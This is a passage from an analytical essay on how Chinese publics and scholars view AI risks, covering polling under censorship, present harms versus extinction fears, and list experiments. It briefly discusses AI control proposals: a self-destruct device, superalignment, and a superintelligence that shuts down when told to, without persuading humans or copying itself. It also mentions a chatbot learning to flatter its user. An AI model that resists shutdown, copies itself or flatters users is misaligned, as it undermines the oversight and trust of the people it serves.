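Qian argues that foreigners often mistake Chinese people's fear of being left behind for enthusiasm about AI. He begins with the 1990s, when the state restructured or closed many of its loss-making enterprises. More than 24 million workers had lost state jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, a district in the north-eastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost theirs. Their employers had also provided housing, medical care and schools, so many workers lost these benefits along with their wages.

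Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Many people concluded that those who failed to find new work were lazy or had not adapted. The anthropologist Xiang Biao called the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to seize each new opportunity because they fear there will never be another.

In Qian's account, people once saw learning English as the last bus, and later learning to code. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite official warnings about its security. Someone in that queue might tell a pollster that AI is beneficial and mean that they can't risk missing it. Qian also cites responses in which 95 per cent of people were willing to accept AI and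 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs.

*The Country Cramming for the AI Revolution* (2026) describes a similar mood at a gathering near Hangzhou in May. Ten professionals in their twenties met at a friend's home to learn to build websites and apps with AI. First they had to get around OpenAI's block on users in China. Many people like them can barely pay the rent, and their generation faces unemployment of 18.9 per cent.

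None of this shows how much of the enthusiasm is really fear. People also queue for things they want, Americans take AI courses too, and Qian accepts that the same person can feel both enthusiasm and fear. Qian's criticism of the polls is stronger. Someone who expects a better life and someone who thinks the country will benefit at their expense could both answer that AI does more good than harm.

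If Qian is right, fear explains better than optimism why critics of AI's present harms are weak in China. People who blame themselves for falling behind are more likely to take a course than to join a campaign, and people who think AI is inevitable see little point in asking anyone to slow it down. But this fatalism has limits, since Wuhan's taxi drivers and Beijing's delivery riders blamed companies for their problems rather than themselves.

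### Polling under censorship

Censorship can distort polls by making people afraid to answer honestly. The students received payment through WeChat, so some may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI was a safe answer. Their choice of surveillance as the greatest concern is better evidence that they answered honestly, since the Chinese state is a major user of surveillance technology, although some students may have been thinking of companies.

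Censorship also affects what people know before a pollster reaches them. The New York Times reports that censors have removed posts about self-driving car crashes after they attracted wide attention online. Some Chinese parents also said they were comfortable with AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful. These people may be sincere, so even a survey designed to uncover hidden opinions would find them optimistic. Public optimism therefore depends partly on political control.

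Chinese people do complain publicly about AI's present harms. A feminist group recently drew attention to online tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes and said its attempts to report the images had failed. The national averages are weak evidence of what such activists think, and they would be more likely than the average respondent to join a camp critical of AI's present harms.

### Is it Chinese culture?

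Some commentators think that fear of runaway machines is a Western idea. A summary above The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), labelled as AI-generated, attributes Chinese scepticism partly to a culture that sees AI as part of nature and not as a destructive force, but gives no evidence for this. The article opens with a more political idea, that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining the people responsible. Finding that reassuring requires trust in the state rather than a particular view of nature.

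Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, suggests that science fiction shaped the people who build AI in the West. Schneider calls this a "hot take" and gives the example of Iain M. Banks, whose novels describe a utopia with superintelligent machines. Such novels might explain why Americans want to build superintelligence, but they don't explain well why some Americans fear it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese AI researchers have read science fiction too, and argues that people everywhere get anxious when the world changes in ways they cannot control.

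Direct evidence counts against a deep cultural barrier. AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese articles about two of the four Western essays probably had more than a million readers each. One user of Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car was already over a cliff. The Chinese public has also feared other technologies, as the feud over genetically modified food showed. And job losses became a leading worry among the policy experts Matt Sheehan surveyed within only two years, which is faster than culture usually changes.

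Recent history explains Chinese optimism better than ancient beliefs about nature do. China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and about 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. The writer Afra Wang, quoted in The New York Times, described a grandmother who once walked for five hours to buy a clock and now has delivery drones flying above her apartment. But if optimism comes from experiences like hers, it should be weaker among young people who have known high unemployment and expensive housing, and national averages cannot show whether it is.

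## Do the tensions exist in academic writing or in private?

Chinese experts have good reasons to be polite in newspapers and at public forums. Academic journals and private conversations reach fewer people, so they could quarrel there without foreigners noticing. The journals contain both sides of the Western argument. Some Chinese scholars think that people who fear runaway machines are missing the real danger, and others think that ordinary AI ethics is too narrow to deal with superintelligence. But they rarely direct these arguments at each other. There is much less evidence about private views.

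### Near worries and far worries

In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on the "near worries" (近忧) and "far worries" (远虑) of AI. Both phrases come from a saying in the *Analects* of Confucius that people who give no thought to what is far off will soon find trouble close at hand. This is almost the opposite of the distraction argument, that worrying about catastrophic risks draws attention away from present harms.

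Ding summarised the essay for English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*. Zhao had four near-term worries: unemployment, AI weapons, people growing apart, and a dilemma about self-driving cars. Zhao's long-term worry was superintelligence, which he considered an existential risk. To make it safe, Zhao wanted people to have almost unlimited energy, so that they and the machines would not compete for it. Zhao also wanted AI systems to contain a kind of bomb that would destroy them if they tried to rewrite their own programs, and thought the world needed a new political order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven".

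Only some of these near-term worries would interest a Western critic of AI's present harms, and Ding's summary doesn't mention bias or surveillance. Zhao evidently thought one person could hold both sets of worries. He returned to the subject in a 2022 book, which Zhou Xuejian reviewed in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*.

Other Chinese authors combine present harms and catastrophic risks more casually. Wang Xingfu (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The arrival of post-human civilisation and ChatGPT's ultimate question"), moves within a paragraph from ChatGPT's biases and hallucinations to whether AI might end human dominance. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence instead distinguishes sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones, like pollution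 from fertiliser, and puts low-quality AI text in the second group.

### The argument that people are the danger

Several Chinese scholars have argued that the threat comes from the people who control AI and not from AI itself. An early example is *"强人工智能"将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), an essay from 2016, the year the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. It runs roughly as follows:

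1. AlphaGo can learn only in a metaphorical sense. It is still a tool, and people build tools precisely because they do some things better than humans.
2. Such machines will not escape human control, except in the sense in which an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can.
3. Proposals to turn human morality into computer code therefore raise no really new problem. The problem is how to stop a few people from using technology, more easily and less visibly, to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity.

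That is close to what American critics of AI's present harms believe. The weak point is the second step, which relies on what machines could do in 2016. The essay discusses a proposal by Stuart Russell, a scientist based in the United States, rather than one by anyone in China.

Yuan Wei reaches a similar conclusion from Marxism in an article whose English title asks whether AI is to rule or serve human beings. Yuan argues that AI's benefits and risks both come from its use, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. A Western critic of the technology companies might fully agree. In China this argument is also a safe way to criticise the power of capital because it draws on the Party's own philosophy, but that does not show whether Yuan believes it.

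Others object to the gloom. Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, accepts in *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence") that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. But Han criticises "popular opinion" for being defeatist about AI while refusing to admit that human nature is changing. Han expects people to improve their intelligence as they improve their machines. Chen Yun (2025), in *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the AI age"), rejects stories of both technological utopia and doomsday. Chen contrasts effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, with the supporters of superalignment. Both terms come from America. Chen is more concerned with lost jobs, with people becoming appendages of machines, and with "technofeudalism", the idea that technology companies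 have become the new lords.

The clearest case of a prominent figure in China setting distant fears aside is a column Lee Kai-Fu wrote for the *New York Times* in June 2017. Lee wrote that worries about machines overtaking people were interesting but not pressing, and that the real threat was AI's effect on jobs and on the balance of power between countries. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Two opposite views"), published by a Chinese science journal the following month, used the column to introduce a long-running disagreement about whether to develop AI at all. The column meets part of the definition of a rivalry because Lee says which problem deserves attention, but he does not accuse any Chinese colleague of distracting people from it.

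Some legal scholars object to both concerns. Sun Xiaoxia (2026), in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI legislation in China"), complains that people lump discrimination, privacy and lost jobs together with loss of control, then demand early and strict regulation of everything. Sun fears that "risk anxiety" will drive the law, and argues that legislators who work from a list of risks may lose sight of what the technology can actually do at each stage. This criticism applies to the broad lists that Chinese regulators favour, but Sun attributes the mistake only to what people often say. Ji Weidong's essay in the same issue of a Hong Kong journal has a foreign target in its title. Its title asks whether accelerationism is a new "Washington Consensus", a reference to the free-market policies that American-backed institutions once urged on poor countries.

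None of these authors attacks longtermism by name. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, calls the longtermist literature "highly instructive" despite the field's bad reputation. Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, also uses an everyday harm to explain the danger of extinction. A chatbot rewarded for making its user happy may learn to flatter, which is a small failure of alignment. A far more capable system with the wrong goal could fail in the same way and do far more harm.

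### The argument that AI ethics is too narrow

Yang Qingfeng, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes the opposite complaint. Yang's *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Rethinking the continuity of AI"), published in 2025 in *Social Sciences in China*, argues against the common view that AI develops continuously from narrow systems through human-level ones to superintelligence. Yang thinks this development has breaks, at which AI turns from a tool into an agent, then into something that holds knowledge of its own, and finally into a new kind of being that changes how humans live.

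If that is right, people cannot simply extend the ethics of today's AI to tomorrow's. Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this at length in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), a report for the World AI Conference. They write that most AI ethics deals with weak or human-level AI and pays little attention to superintelligence. They call the popular view of AI as a mere tool short-termist and somewhat harmful, because it leads people to overlook risks that ordinary tools do not have.

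A Western risk advocate could have written that. But the ethicists Yang and colleagues name as having neglected the subject are foreign. They fault the American philosopher Michael Slote for lacking a vision of the future, because a 2015 handbook of virtue ethics left out AI, and the British scholar Paul Siemers for ignoring superintelligence.

Yang and colleagues publicly criticise one Chinese organisation by name, Concordia AI. Under its framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, companies identify risks, set thresholds, and then analyse, evaluate and reduce the dangers. Yang and colleagues accept that this works for ordinary AI but think it fails against human-level AI and superintelligence, because nobody can calculate the probabilities or draw clear boundaries around the risks. But Concordia AI also advocates on catastrophic risks, and its framework includes loss of control as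 one of four kinds of risk. So both sides are worried about advanced AI and disagree about how to manage its risks.

The same is true of Yang's criticism of individual remedies. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) dismisses a "Gödel bomb", which seems to be Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct device, and notes that its proposer has abandoned it. Yang also questions superalignment, which requires the weak to control the strong. Yang proposes instead that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends in themselves, and so shut down when told to, without talking them out of it or copying itself. It is not obvious why a machine that wanted to survive would accept that principle.

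The Fudan report is also less hostile to present-harm ethics than its main complaint suggests. Yang and colleagues include questions that any American critic of present harms would recognise, such as who controls the data, who profits from automation and who bears the costs. Their main example of the new kind of risk is itself a present harm, the suicide of an American man who had become emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini and whose father sued the company. Yang and colleagues treat the case as an early sign of how AI may remake human relationships, whereas Western campaigners would treat it as a case about a dangerous product.

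One part of the report could start an argument. Yang and colleagues sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, with the aim of making China strong in science and technology. They put fairness and the digital divide among the issues that hold innovation back, and recommend caution because mishandling them could cause a social crisis. They put privacy and the alignment of AI with human values among the problems that engineers can solve. A scholar of discrimination might well resent seeing fairness classed as an obstacle. No published reply making that objection has been found, though the report's nine expert advisers included scholars from eight institutions other than Fudan, and some of them would have been obvious candidates to write one.

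### Surveillance in the abstract

Chinese scholars have also written about the use of AI to control people, the present harm they need to be most careful in discussing. Ren (2020) published three articles on AI and politics that year, including one about social control. The introduction to an English translation describes all three as thoughtful, "if quite abstract". Tao's *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age* has a more direct title. Biopolitics means the exercise of power over people's bodies and daily lives.

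Writing abstractly can protect a Chinese scholar who discusses surveillance, but it is weak evidence of fear because philosophers everywhere write abstractly. Comparing what a scholar publishes in Chinese with what they publish abroad would be a better test.

These articles show that both arguments exist in Chinese academic writing, but not how common either is. Nobody seems to have graded thousands of Chinese papers, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did with English ones. Open confrontation was rare in the English papers too, so a few Chinese articles criticising foreigners, "popular opinion" or a rival method are about what one would expect even if China had a public rivalry.

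### What outsiders can learn about private views

The most direct evidence of private views is still Matt Sheehan's two informal surveys, each of about a dozen people in Chinese AI policy. They show that Chinese experts have priorities and will state them to a foreigner they presumably trust, but they could not show whether these experts argue with one another about them.

Larger collections of statements don't help on this point. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by Chinese and American experts, starting from Chinese terms for general AI, existential risk and alignment. They reported an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worried about existential risk. But they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe debates over how plausible those risks are, so a Chinese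 professor who thought the subject a distraction would probably not have appeared in their results. They also say that they offer no insight into private discussions among policymakers.

Closed meetings present a similar problem. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring Chinese and Western scientists together in private and publish a joint statement afterward. In 2023 the participants asked leading AI developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. Researchers on bias might object to such a large claim on scarce money, depending on what counts as safety, but a meeting of people who already fear catastrophe is unlikely to show whether they do. The published statement also records only what the participants could agree on.

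In an essay on a Tsinghua University website, someone close to China's AI conferences makes the rare admission that public consensus at these events may not mean much. Tsinghua CISS (2025) describes scientists and policymakers who "nodded gravely" as Geoffrey Hinton warned a Shanghai audience in July 2025 that AI might threaten humanity's survival. It says that experts sign declarations, but the world returns to fierce competition "the moment the panels end". That competition is the general race to develop AI, not a contest between critics of its present harms and people concerned about its catastrophic risks.

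Visitors and reporters hear more informal talk. Three contributors to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) travelled to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and wrote about safety and governance as well as chips, data and business. A visitor can notice which subjects fill a room and what people say over lunch. But the Chinese experts who talk to foreign analysts tend to be those who are used to it, and they know who is listening. Thompson spent two weeks calling and emailing a dozen experts on China and AI, which is a good way to collect informed opinion about Chinese views, though only second-hand.

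Lin interviewed Chinese engineers and safety specialists, but their lack of alarm matched what Chinese officials were saying that month. The interviewees may have agreed with the officials, or they may have been careful about what they told a reporter, and it is impossible to tell which from an interview.

The Logogram essay on Chinese scientists gives a useful reason not to dismiss everything Chinese experts say as a performance. Most of its sources are in Chinese, and many are speeches to purely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad, so the warnings in them were probably not meant to fool foreigners. The essay does allow that some experts repeat an official message, and that others talk about safety to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. Those motives would make their warnings insincere, but they would not suggest that the experts were hiding a dispute.

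### Preference falsification and the list experiment

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view one does not hold because of expected rewards or penalties. *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) uses the idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. Many people disliked their governments but pretended not to, so each underestimated how many others felt the same. Silence is a milder form of concealment. A professor who never writes about police cameras has not lied, but readers cannot tell what the professor thinks of them.

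Researchers can measure some of this with a list experiment, a survey method that hides each person's answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many Chinese AI engineers agree that talk of runaway AI distracts from the harm AI does now. The steps would be:

1. Divide 1,000 engineers at random into two groups of 500.
2. Show the first group three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work". Ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. Suppose the average answer is 1.5.
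3. Show the second group the same three statements plus the one about distraction, and ask the same question. Suppose the average is 1.8.
4. Subtract. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30 per cent of engineers agree with the extra statement.

Not even the researcher knows which engineers these are. If only 10 per cent agree when asked openly, roughly 20 per cent are hiding their opinion.

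The method is imprecise, especially with small groups. With typical variation in the answers, the estimate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. With 25 people in each group, the margin would be about 50 points, too wide to be useful. The Chinese experts who might take part in a public rivalry probably number in the dozens or low hundreds, so a list experiment could measure opinion among engineers or students but not among the leading figures. The method also doesn't hide the answer of someone who agrees with every statement on the list, and people who suspect a trick may still lie.

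Political scientists have used list experiments in China to study support for the government. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four of them in an online survey. Support was about 25 percentage points lower in each than in response to direct questions. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found a larger gap in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90 per cent of their respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. The researchers consider the list estimates an upper limit, since some people may not have trusted the list.

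None of these results concerns AI. They show that many Chinese people conceal opposition to the Party, which can have serious consequences if expressed. Thinking that bias matters more than superintelligence, or the reverse, isn't opposition to the Party, so people have much less reason to hide it. The results are more relevant to views on state surveillance, because an honest answer about it could amount to criticizing the government. There appears to be no published list experiment on Chinese views of AI risk.

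### Three readings of public silence

Chinese experts might avoid a public quarrel because they agree, because they do not care enough to argue, or because they are holding back. Each explanation predicts different evidence.

**Agreement** would mean that experts think both kinds of danger deserve attention and are broadly content with how officials divide it. They should say much the same in private as in public, and Chinese scholars who move abroad should not start attacking one side. A large new budget for either cause should provoke little protest. Zhao's essay and the mixed contents of the Fudan report fit this reading. Sheehan's surveys fit it less well, because his contacts did not treat the dangers as equal in private. They could still agree with each other about the order, but the average of a dozen rankings cannot show that.

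If the explanation is **indifference**, few people care enough about the comparison to argue over it. Articles on catastrophic risk should be scarce or perfunctory, and most engineers should be thinking about something else. A quarrel should become more likely as Chinese models improve or large sums of money become involved. Lin's interviews support this explanation, as does the small amount of safety research from Huang Tiejun's academy. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. But indifference doesn't describe scholars like Ren well, or Yang Qingfeng, who has written about little else lately. It probably fits the companies better than the philosophers.

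**Self-censorship** would mean that people disagree but keep it quiet. They would say different things anonymously or from abroad than they say openly. They would also be quietest on the most sensitive subjects, and their opinions would shift when the official line did. The prediction about sensitive subjects holds for state surveillance, but hardly for a choice between research priorities.

A recent shift in the official line offers a partial test of self-censorship. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication, though others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. If self-censorship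 is strong, Chinese scholars should now be slower to dismiss fears of extinction and quicker to express them. Gao Wen still put development first in Hong Kong about two weeks later, but this did not contradict *Qiushi*, which had not called for a slowdown. A Chinese academic who now wrote that talk of extinction distracts from real harms would contradict the journal, or come close, so that argument was safer to make before November.
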